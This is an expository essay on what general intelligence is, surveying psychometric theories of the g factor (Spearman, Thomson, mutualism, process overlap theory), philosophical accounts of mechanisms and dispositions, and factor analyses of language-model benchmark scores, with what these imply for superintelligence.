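# General intelligence: its features and mechanisms, and what they imply for superintelligence

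## What general intelligence and superintelligence mean, and how intelligence can be taken apart

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and succeed at a wide range of tasks. Humans have far more of it than other animals, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long tried to build machines that have it. A superintelligence would be an intellect that greatly outperformed humans in almost every kind of thinking. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what general intelligence consists of. Some think it is a single capacity that shows in everything a person does, while others think it is a bundle of separable abilities. Still others use the term only as a label for broad success, which they think has no single cause.

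The disagreement matters for what machines could become. If intelligence comes mostly from one general method, improving that method raises performance nearly everywhere, and a machine that is well ahead of people in one field probably won't stay behind in the rest for long. If it comes from many specialised methods, engineers have to improve each of them, and a machine can be far ahead in mathematics and still poor at running a shop. Forecasts of superintelligence usually depend on one of these views, whether or not the forecaster says so.

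### What the definitions pick out

The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1987) complained that his colleagues used "intelligence" for three different things. Some meant the sum of a person's mental abilities, or everything the person knows and can do at a given time. Others meant the general factor, a single statistical dimension that summarises most of what different mental tests have in common. Gottfredson (1998) wrote in *The General Intelligence Factor* that most intelligence experts had come to use this factor as their working definition. A third, "contextualist" group started from a wide variety of abilities and skills. Jensen saw no scientific value in arguing over definitions, which are conventions, but he wanted one word to stand for one concept.

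In December 1994, the *Wall Street Journal* printed a statement signed by 52 professors in intelligence research and allied fields. It defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement after *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, set off an angry dispute in the American press that autumn. It lists 25 short conclusions that she considered mainstream among researchers. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997) reprints the statement and recounts its history.

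The statement's authority is hard to judge. Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign it. Of these, 100 answered before the deadline, and 48 of those declined. Only seven of the 48 said that the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four rejected the concept of general intelligence as not useful. Gottfredson warned against drawing inferences from who was missing, since she had overlooked some suitable scholars and could not reach others that week. Most of the 25 conclusions also concern differences in IQ between individuals and between groups, which is a separate matter from what a capable mind is made of.

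The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they identified three features shared by ten psychologists' definitions: an individual interacting with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and then expressed this definition as a formula. They had chosen the ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. But they also found their definition compatible with others, including Anne Anastasi's, which treats intelligence as a composite of several functions,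 and Jensen's, which treats it as a general factor in all types of performance. Their definition therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence is one thing or many.

Legg and Hutter saw no conflict with the 52 signatories either, since reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent reach its goals. But they declined to define intelligence by a fixed list of such capacities. They treat it as the effect of those capacities, and a machine might get the same effect from capacities that people lack.

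Definitions also differ on whether intelligence is what a system can do now or how well it learns. A child learns fast but can do little, while an adult can do a great deal but may learn more slowly. Legg and Hutter attribute the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience, and success in the very long run may require only trying every solution. They therefore defined intelligence in terms of learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), an early paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI developer Peter Voss defined general intelligence entirely by learning, as the ability to learn anything in principle. Its mark is acquiring knowledge and skills, however few the system starts with.

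AGI usually means an AI system of roughly human breadth, where breadth is the range of tasks and environments in which a system performs well. But the term can cover anything from animal-level ability to something close to superintelligence. Voss applied it to animal-level ability, which was the first target for his own prototype. In the philosophical paper *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) describe a typical reading of AGI as a system better than the smartest human at every task people now do.

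The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* takes its version from his 2014 book, which defines it as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however strong, because it performs well in only one domain. An earlier version, which Barack and Jaegle quote, used the best human brains as the comparison and named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The later version doesn't specify which humans serve as the comparison. A LessWrong entry requires a superintelligence to be better than all humans by a significant margin, except in domains where performance has a ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, where it need only play perfectly. The EA Forum topic page also counts enhanced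 biological minds as candidates, and lists speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence.

Bostrom's definition sets a threshold relative to people, whereas the 1994 signatories describe a capability inside a person, and Legg and Hutter describe a scale on which the human level has no special place. A vast collection of specialised programs, each far better than people in its own field, would meet Bostrom's definition if it covered enough fields and counted as one intellect, but a brilliant learner that began learning yesterday would not yet meet it. Superintelligence in this sense does not require intelligence to be a single thing, although some arguments that it will arrive quickly depend on that assumption.

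### Features and mechanisms

A feature of a system is something it can do, which an observer can describe and measure without knowing how the system does it. For example, a person can remember a new phone number for half a minute before dialing it. Alfred Binet included the recall of digits in the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and it can be scored without a theory of memory. A mechanism is the parts and operations that produce a feature. Some process in the brain keeps the digits available to a person, while a telephone handset stores them in electronic memory. The handset does this so easily that Legg and Hutter doubt whether tasks of this kind test a machine's intelligence at all.

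In *Functional analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) described a way of moving from a feature towards its mechanism. He explained a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, so that exercising them in the right order results in, or amounts to, exercising the original. The order must be definite enough to draw as a flow chart. His plainest example is an assembly line, which can make the finished product because each worker or machine can do one limited task and the tasks are done in a certain order.

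A rough analysis of the phone number example might be that the listener recognises each spoken digit, holds the sounds in order for a second or two, silently repeats them before they fade, keeps repeating them until the phone is at hand, and then turns each sound into a key press. Psychologists call the system that holds and refreshes the sounds working memory. An analysis like this can be wrong, but an experimenter can test it. If silent repetition keeps the digits in memory, listeners who have to talk about something else before dialling should forget them more often.

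Cummins also gave a standard for when such an analysis is worth having. The component capacities should be less sophisticated than the capacity they explain and different in type, and the way they are organised should account for much of that capacity. The breakdown above is explanatory because repeating a sound is simpler than remembering a number, whereas saying that people remember numbers because they have a good faculty for numbers explains nothing. A theorist makes the same mistake by explaining general intelligence with a general problem-solver in the head, because the problem-solver still has to be analysed.

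A functional analysis can do its job without naming a single part. A person ignorant of cookery can bake a cake from a recipe, Cummins observed, and each step is something the whole cook does. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, describe a more demanding kind of explanation. Mechanisms, on their account, are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is signalling between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the binding changes that cell's electrical state. The cells have to lie close enough together, and the steps have to come in the right order and at the right rate. If nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, the explanation has a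 hole in it. (Other philosophers word the definition differently, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes, they have generally avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions.)

A mechanistic explanation of how someone remembers and dials a phone number would therefore identify the cells that keep the digits, what those cells do to keep them, and how their activity leads to the movement of a finger. A neuroscientist can use the functional breakdown to decide what to look for. Machamer and colleagues treat a function as the role that a part and its activity play in a mechanism, and Cummins thought that biologists should ideally continue their analyses down to the level of physiology. For human intelligence that was a distant prospect in 1994, when Gottfredson and her co-signatories called the underlying brain processes "still little understood". Cummins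 thought that psychology perhaps relied on functional analysis more than any other science did. When psychologists say that intelligence "consists of" certain abilities, they are often giving a functional analysis, without claiming which parts of the brain do what.

### The objection that intelligence is a disposition

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. Something can have a disposition without showing it. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. They think it is a mistake to identify intelligence with any mechanism, because a mechanism is defined by its parts, its activities and their organisation, so any change in the organisation makes a different mechanism. If intelligence were a mechanism, two people with differently organised brains would differ in intelligence for that reason alone. Yet people with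 dramatically different brains can be equally intelligent, an animal may match a person at a particular task, and an artificial neural network may be intelligent without a brain.

Barack and Jaegle reject the idea that mechanisms can be defended by reducing them to an outline, with the details left out so that it fits many different brains and machines. They argue that an outline is no longer a mechanism, and that different outlines may still produce equally intelligent behaviour. They also argue that an outline describes only what is inside the agent, which is the wrong place to look for the relevant details.

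This last point leads to their main thesis, that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out across Manhattan for the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns but gets there, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives far sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander. Without the notebook or the grid, the ability to navigate shrinks or disappears, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that the man alone never had it. To avoid counting everything in the surroundings, even oxygen, as part of the intelligent system, they leave out whatever every type of task needs and keep what matters to the task in question.

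They conclude that intelligence exists only relative to a context and a set of tasks, that comparisons across agents and contexts are ill-posed, and that AGI "in the strict sense" is impossible. The obvious counterexample is a machine that beats the smartest human at everything. They reply that the technology behind such a machine would also have changed the context in which people live and work, so they consider it uncharitable to compare the machine with people who lack that technology.

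The argument from different mechanisms is sound, though limited in scope, and it restricts what we can infer about machines from studying people. If people forget digits because they cannot silently repeat them fast enough, that limit applies to human memory but not to a phone's. Similarly, a discovery about how people reason would not show that every intelligent system must reason the same way, or that machines must have the same limits as people.

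Barack and Jaegle's thesis still allows us to analyse a particular mind. Cummins also started from dispositions but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that because only some things dissolve in water, something about those things must make them dissolve, and that needs explaining. The same reasoning applies to the listener who remembers the phone number. We can find out how the listener did it, even though a handset would have stored the number by other means. Barack and Jaegle could accept this, since they expressly present their thesis as a claim about which systems are intelligent, not about how to assess intelligence. Findings about one mind can also apply to other systems, though how far a result about brains applies to computers depends on the case. Cummins argued that where organisation explains most of an ability, a person and a machine may solve a problem in substantially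 the same way, whereas a bell and a synthesizer that make the same sound have little in common.

The analysis can also include context. Notto's notebook is a part that stores directions, much as a slip of paper could store the phone number, and an investigator can remove it and observe the effect. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons once someone has fixed the tasks, the context and a measure of success. A claim about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense needs little more than that, because it concerns domains people care about in something like the present world, not every possible context. The impossibility argument therefore applies to a stricter notion than the one most of the debate is about. It is still fair to ask anyone who reports that a machine has overtaken people what tools the people had.

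### Three questions about superintelligence

Machines already recall digits far better than any person, but that alone has not made any of them generally intelligent. Predicting how much an improvement in one part of intelligence would help the rest requires knowing whether general intelligence is one capacity or several. Evidence comes from the test scores of people and AI systems, formal definitions, the design of minds, and how much human abilities depend on culture. It also matters whether the parts can be improved past the human level, and by how much, since some may run into limits that have nothing to do with brains. How fast that could happen depends on whether one missing part is holding the others back, and on whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up the work on all of them.

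## The general factor in human test scores and what could produce it

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at imagining how an object would look from another side. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. It is the main reason to think that general intelligence might be one thing, but a mind made of many separate parts could produce the same pattern.

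### Spearman's schoolboys

Charles Spearman first reported the pattern in *General Intelligence* (1904), after testing children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school. In one test, he played two notes on a single-string instrument and asked which was higher. At the preparatory school, he compared the boys' accuracy on this test with their age-adjusted ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics, and with a ranking of their musical ability. All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch.

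Spearman noticed that the six measures kept almost the same order throughout the table. Classics had the strongest correlations with the rest, French came next, and music came last. He explained this by supposing that every activity drew on one common function, though to different degrees. If classics correlates with that function at 0.9 and music at 0.7, they should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. He named his law the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function", but his wording allowed for a common function "or group of Functions". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group of them.

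Spearman's numbers were less reliable than his conclusion. His main results from the preparatory school came from only 22 boys, all of them taking music lessons. He also raised his correlations to allow for measurement error. He used two formulas to estimate the correlation between what pitch and music had in common and what the school subjects had in common. One gave 1.04, which is higher than a real correlation can be, and the other gave 0.96. He took the mean and reported a perfect match. Later researchers have not found such a close match. Kovacs and Conway cite a "0.30 barrier", meaning that simple laboratory tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30. The positive manifold, however, has held up in hundreds of studies.

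### How a general factor comes out of a table of correlations

Factor analysis replaces many correlated scores with a few dimensions that carry most of their information. Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and we scale each score to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. We then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of one half. The variance of the sum is therefore a quarter of the total of the entries in the correlation table. The table has four 1s on the diagonal and twelve entries of 0.5, which add up to 10, so the variance of the sum is 2.5. This is the first eigenvalue of the table, and it is 62.5% of the total variance. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each, or 12.5% of the total.

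This sum is a principal component, so it includes some of the variance specific to each test. A common factor only has to explain the correlations between tests. In this example, it would correlate with each test at about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and would account for half of the variance. In Spearman's own table, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of about 4.1 out of 6, so it accounts for 68% of the variance. According to Kovacs and Conway, the general factor, which psychologists call *g*, usually accounts for 40% or 50% of the variance in large and varied sets of tests.

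When all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold, we can always extract one factor that correlates positively with every test. This general factor, *g*, is a mathematical consequence of the correlations, so finding it is no further discovery, although its size reflects how strong they are. The correlations themselves still need to be explained. Some abilities might have turned out to be negatively related, since time spent on chess leaves less for Latin.

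Some critics suspect that test scores correlate because test designers kept only the tests that did. Kovacs and Conway reject this, partly because of research on working memory. In a typical "complex span" test, a person reads sentences aloud while trying to remember the last word of each. Scores on these tests correlate with one another, even though researchers designed the tests from a theory of memory and never required them to correlate.

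### The hierarchy of abilities

One general factor doesn't describe the scores completely. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1938, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several independent "primary mental abilities" and no general one. But the abilities turned out to correlate with one another, and analyzing those correlations yields a higher-level general factor.

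The standard description today is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines Raymond Cattell and John Horn's work on broad abilities with John Carroll's survey of factor-analytic studies. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, draw it as a tree. Test scores are at the bottom, then narrow abilities such as inductive reasoning, then the broad abilities they belong to, and *g* is at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on earlier knowledge), crystallised ability (using what one has already learned), visual-spatial ability, speed and retrieval from memory.

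The general factor, *g*, is hard to distinguish from fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities below it in the hierarchy. Several studies have found that the two correlate perfectly or almost perfectly. According to one review of 14 such studies, most were too small to detect a difference, but the only one that was large enough also found the two to be identical. Researchers can also leave *g* out of the model and let the broad abilities correlate. That version fits the scores too, but leaves the correlations unexplained.

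Different sets of tests yield nearly the same *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, in which the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. The next calculation shows that this doesn't imply that all the tests measure the same thing inside people's heads.

### One cause or many small ones

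The simplest explanation is that a single cause affects performance on every test. Spearman later proposed a "mental energy". Jensen suggested that people differ in the speed of their mental operations, and Hans Eysenck emphasised how efficiently nerves transmit signals. On this view, a faster brain is like a computer with a faster clock, which runs every program faster. If each test correlates with speed at 0.71, and the tests have nothing else in common, any two will correlate at about 0.5.

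In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without such a cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them. A person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and their strengths vary between people independently and by the same amount. If each test uses a random half of them, each uses about 500, and any two tests share about 250. The correlation between two tests is their shared variance divided by the variance of one test, which is 250 divided by 500, or again 0.5.

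The theory can also reproduce the order in Spearman's table. If one test uses 81% of the bonds and another uses 49%, they will share about 40%, and their correlation will be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. This is the same figure as before, but it comes from the square root of each test's share of bonds instead of its dependence on a common function. The theory also explains why different sets of tests agree. If two sets of 20 tests have no test in common, and every test uses half of the bonds, their total scores will correlate at 20/21, or 0.95, the same figure that a single common cause would give.

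Kovacs and Conway cite a 2009 proof by Bartholomew and colleagues that no statistical method can distinguish the sampling theory from a single general factor. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue more broadly in *Unsocial Intelligence* that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but can't rule out other causes that would produce the same scores. One response they suggest is to treat *g* only as shorthand for the correlations.

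Thomson's theory also has problems. Jensen and Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests correlate highly with *g*, although a narrow test should use few bonds. They also pointed out that some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, despite looking like nearly the same task. Finally, damage to one part of the brain can destroy a very specific ability, whereas losing bonds that many tests share should harm many abilities.

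### Abilities that help each other grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed that the correlations develop during childhood because mental abilities help each other. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They compare the mind to a lake. A lake with clean water may also have more fish and a greater variety of plants, but nobody needs to suppose that lakes have a hidden quality that causes all three. The parts of the lake affect one another.

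They call this mutualism and express it with an equation that ecologists use for populations of cooperating species:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of one mental process, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach by itself, given the brain resources available to it. The first half of the equation makes the process grow quickly and then level off. The second half adds the help it gets from every other process, where $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps process $i$.

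Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 mental processes each. In one version, the processes did not strengthen each other, but their limits correlated at 0.5, which is equivalent to giving them a common cause. In another, the limits were unrelated, but each process strengthened every other with a weight of 0.05. Both versions produced scores that correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted both sets.

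Each process stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus 0.05 times the level of each of the others. Solving the 16 equations gives a final level proportional to the process's own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. Because every process shares that sum, a person whose limits are slightly high on average tends to end up ahead in all of them. The expected correlation between any two processes is 0.51. The processes also raise each other's levels a great deal, so one with an average limit of 3 ends up at about 12.

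One person may have a high sum because of an excellent memory, another because of language, and a third because nothing is particularly weak, so the sum is not a single cause in Spearman's sense. The model can also reproduce the hierarchy of abilities. When the processes were divided into four groups and helped each other strongly within a group (0.08) but weakly between groups (0.02), the model produced four factors with a general factor above them.

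### Overlapping processes and bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it has fewer and less random parts. Every test requires some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests use the executive processes, so scores on tests of different subjects correlate. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) call them executive attention processes and stress that there are several, none of which is general intelligence.

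The theory also says how the processes combine. For one person and one test question, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D} \frac{e^{s_l}}{1+e^{s_l}}, \qquad s_l = \sum_{m=1}^{C} a_l(\theta_{lm} - b_l)$$

There are $D$ domains, such as the executive and the spatial, and $C$ processes within each. $\theta_{lm}$ is how good the person is at process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_l$ is how much the question demands of that domain, and $a_l$ is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain, because the model multiplies the probabilities for the different domains.

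Suppose a person has a 50% chance of getting the executive part of a puzzle right and a 90% chance of getting the spatial part right, and needs both to solve it. The chance of solving it is 45%. Perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%, whereas raising the executive part to 90% would raise it to 81%. The executive processes are a bottleneck that can hide a person's special talents.

In this theory *g* summarises the correlations but causes none of them, much as "general health" summarises the state of a person's heart, lungs and joints. Kovacs and Conway later interpreted IQ the same way in *What Is IQ?*. When they simulated scores from their theory, which includes no general ability, a standard model with *g* at the top still fitted the scores. Burgoyne and colleagues agree with most of the theory but question the claim that *g* is not a cause. They argue that if shared executive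 processes cause the correlations, it seems reasonable to model *g* as a cause. They also ask why fluid reasoning should count as a real ability and *g* should not, when the two are so hard to separate. They accept that statistical modelling can't settle the question.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

The theories predict the same correlations, but their predictions differ about what would happen if someone improved one part of the mind. If a single cause such as speed produces the correlations, increasing it should raise scores on every test, while improving a skill that only one test uses should raise scores on that test alone. Under Thomson's theory, if every test uses half of the bonds, strengthening all the bonds behind one test should help another test about half as much. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit of one process eventually raises each of the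 others by a sixth as much. Experiments that train one ability and then test the others for long enough afterwards are therefore better for distinguishing the theories than more correlations would be.

Following the same people over time can also help distinguish these explanations. If mutualism is right, children with good vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and good reasoners should gain more in vocabulary. Cattell expected the influence to run mostly from reasoning to knowledge. A single cause would make both rise together, and neither would need to rise first. In a well-known 1949 result, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, but a high correlation between the ages of 11 and 18. Mutualism predicts this because, in the model, a child's starting level and growth rate don't affect where growth stops.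 The result is only weak support, however, since tests for infants may measure different things from later tests.

The rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, is another natural experiment. Scores on reasoning puzzles such as Raven's Matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, rose by as much as 15 points in a generation. Vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If one general ability had improved, the gains should have been more even. Some defenders of *g* reply that the rise had nothing to do with *g*, but other researchers dispute this. The uneven gains also count against mutualism with equal weights, because better reasoning should have improved vocabulary too, though Van der Maas and colleagues do allow unequal weights.

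Kovacs and Conway put most weight on evidence from brain damage. One injury can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while another does the reverse, and injuries can separate fluid reasoning from crystallised knowledge in the same way. If people used a single general ability for both kinds of test, an injury to it should harm both. This is strong evidence against a general problem-solving ability used in every test. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the brain's many specialised parts share some property, such as the speed or quality of their connections. But researchers have not found a shared property that explains enough of the differences in *g*. The condition of the brain's white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, explains only about 10% of them.

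Executive processes are more strongly related to intelligence. Tests of working memory capacity can correlate with it at up to 0.80, compared with 0.30 for simpler tasks. When Burgoyne and colleagues re-analysed earlier data, attention control had a stronger relationship with *g* than any other broad ability in the model. They also describe a study of 567 young adults in which two aspects of attention control, keeping relevant information active and letting go of information that no longer mattered, explained 58% of the differences in reading comprehension. These findings are correlations, and Burgoyne and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested whether attention control is critical to solving reasoning puzzles like Raven's.

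Some of the best evidence for a bottleneck comes from an experiment by John Duncan and colleagues. They showed people two streams of letters and digits and asked them to read the letters from one stream aloud. Near the end of each trial, a sign told them whether to switch to the other stream. Some people kept ignoring the sign, although they could repeat the instruction before and after the test. Almost everyone with a fluid-reasoning score equivalent to an IQ below 85 did this, but very few people scoring above 100 did. When the experimenters pointed out each error, the same people performed normally. They understood the task and had the specific skills for it, but had failed to keep the goal active.

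A bottleneck would also explain why *g* accounts for more of the differences among low scorers than among high scorers, a pattern that Spearman discovered. People who often fail at the executive part of a question get similar scores on different tests, because their special talents make little difference to the result. Those talents affect scores more in people who rarely fail at that part. A bottleneck also fits the evidence from reaction times. Larson and Alderton found in 1990 that people's slowest responses correlated with *g* almost twice as strongly as their fastest, as one would expect if *g* partly reflects lapses of attention.

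This evidence makes a single general ability unlikely and several shared processes more likely. The other explanations could still all be partly true, and Kovacs and Conway's own model allows for both white matter and mutualism as additional sources of *g*.

### What people have in common

All of these theories are about why people differ. Kovacs and Conway ask us to imagine the last survivor of a meteor impact, who could still think but would not have *g*, because *g* exists only when there are several people to compare. Jensen similarly wrote that an investigator could discover a mental process by observing one person, but would need to observe many people to discover a factor.

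A part of the mind can be essential and still not explain why people differ in *g*. If everyone's memory for faces worked equally well, it would produce no differences in scores, even though losing it would be disabling. In the mutualism simulation, for example, the weights that make the processes help each other are identical in all 1,000 people. These weights cause the correlations, but comparing high scorers with low scorers would not reveal them.

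*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues on evolutionary grounds that nearly all humans must share most of the machinery of intelligence. Complex organs need many parts that work together. Suppose that an eye required five independent genes and that each was present in 20% of the population. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Parts therefore have to become nearly universal before natural selection can build a complex organ from them. Yudkowsky concludes that the differences between people are a surface layer and that AI researchers should study "the vast store of complexity that separates a human from an amoeba".

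The argument is persuasive about which parts people have. It applies less to how large, fast or reliable those parts are, which can vary even among people who have all the same parts. Jensen's theory of mental speed requires exactly this kind of variation. So researchers might still find a real and important component by studying *g*, but they can't use it to determine how many other components there are. The division of work within psychology makes this easy to forget. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that one field studies the mechanisms people share and another studies the dimensions on which they differ. The broad abilities listed by the second field are not a list of the mechanisms studied by the first.

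### IQ beyond the human range

An IQ score is a person's rank in a population, placed on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 reaches 130, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one in 32,000 would reach 160. At 195, the expected number of people in the whole world is about one. The formula still produces numbers above that, but they don't correspond to any performance, so nobody can say which problems a mind with an IQ of 250 would solve that one with an IQ of 220 would not. The same problem applies when people describe a superintelligence as a machine with an IQ of 1,000, as they sometimes do.

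Researchers could avoid this by measuring performance directly, for instance by counting how many digits a system can remember or timing how long it takes to prove a theorem, but they would then have many scales instead of one. A single number is useful for people because human abilities are correlated, and that correlation may not hold outside the range anyone has observed. Even within that range, *g* explains less of the variation among high scorers than among low scorers. In Duncan's task, for example, remembering to follow the sign separates someone with an IQ of 80 from someone with an IQ of 100, but people at 120 and 150 can both already do it, so perfecting that ability would not help either of them.

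The likely effects of a large improvement therefore depend on what produces *g*. If the cause is something like speed, and it can keep increasing, most abilities might continue to rise together. If executive processes are a bottleneck, improving them stops helping once they no longer limit performance. In the earlier puzzle, raising the executive part from 90% to 100% would improve the result by only a ninth, and any further progress would have to come from spatial ability.

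Under mutualism, abilities can grow without limit if the processes strengthen each other enough. In the simulation, each process gets a total weight of 0.75 from the other 15. Unlimited growth would begin if that total reached 1, which needs individual weights of only 0.067 instead of 0.05. Van der Maas and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and tell modellers to avoid it, and they note that adding a little random noise to such models prevents it. They designed the equation to explain children's test scores, and it is not evidence that a real mind, human or artificial, could grow this way.

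Ability can extend beyond the top of the IQ scale, and a machine could beat everyone at every test in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model even if *g* causes nothing. But we could not tell from its scores alone whether one improvement or hundreds had produced them. The same problem arises with the general factor that Krakauer and others have found among AI models.

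## One score or many when AI systems are tested

AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. If we treat each system like a person who has taken several mental tests, we can calculate how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate. Researchers have mostly done this with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this tendency is stronger than in people. But the models differ from a sample of people in ways that make the correlations harder to interpret.

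### The general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used test scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models they found were near copies of one another, so they kept only 591. They chose 12 tests, on subjects ranging from school mathematics to medicine and European history. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, whereas mental tests in people typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

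Test scores correlate more strongly in models than in people partly because of the tests used. All 12 used text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, so they had more in common than the parts of a full IQ test. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler IQ tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Models' scores are also more reliable, because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

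The researchers expected the tests to fall into four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. The statistical model they built on that assumption produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. This result is weak evidence against the human categories, since two of the three reasoning tests were really mathematics tests. It is still a reason not to assume that the abilities of AI systems divide up as people's do.

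Model size is one likely cause of the general factor. Models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, had higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54), though the gains were largest below about 10 billion parameters. A bigger model might do better at everything because one general method works better with more parameters, or because the model can hold more separate skills. Factor analysis can't distinguish these possibilities in machines or in people, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out.

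Ilić and Gignac left open whether the models show intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills picked up in training. They named their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid prejudging the question. Krakauer nevertheless cites their research as concluding that the models show achievement rather than intelligence.

### Why the correlations may be misleading

Krakauer collected scores for 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, even more than in the larger study. He gives three reasons to be cautious about such figures.

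The first is that later models are better at everything. Suppose that two models from 2023 score 45 and 35 in mathematics, and 35 and 45 in history. Two models from 2025 score 85 and 75 in mathematics, and 75 and 85 in history. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. Yet across all four models the two subjects correlate at 0.88, because both scores rose by 40 points in two years. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, but the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

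Models are also trained on overlapping collections of internet text. If one model is trained on more of the same text than another, it will do better on both history and chemistry questions, whether or not it reasons any better. Developers also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, and a company that trains for all five will score higher on all of them than one that prepares less. Correcting for release dates removes neither effect.

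Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. He divided the models into four periods and analysed scores on four of the benchmarks separately for each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance between March 2023 and March 2024, when most companies were making similar models larger. It accounted for only 64% after September 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. He suggests that models have begun to specialise.

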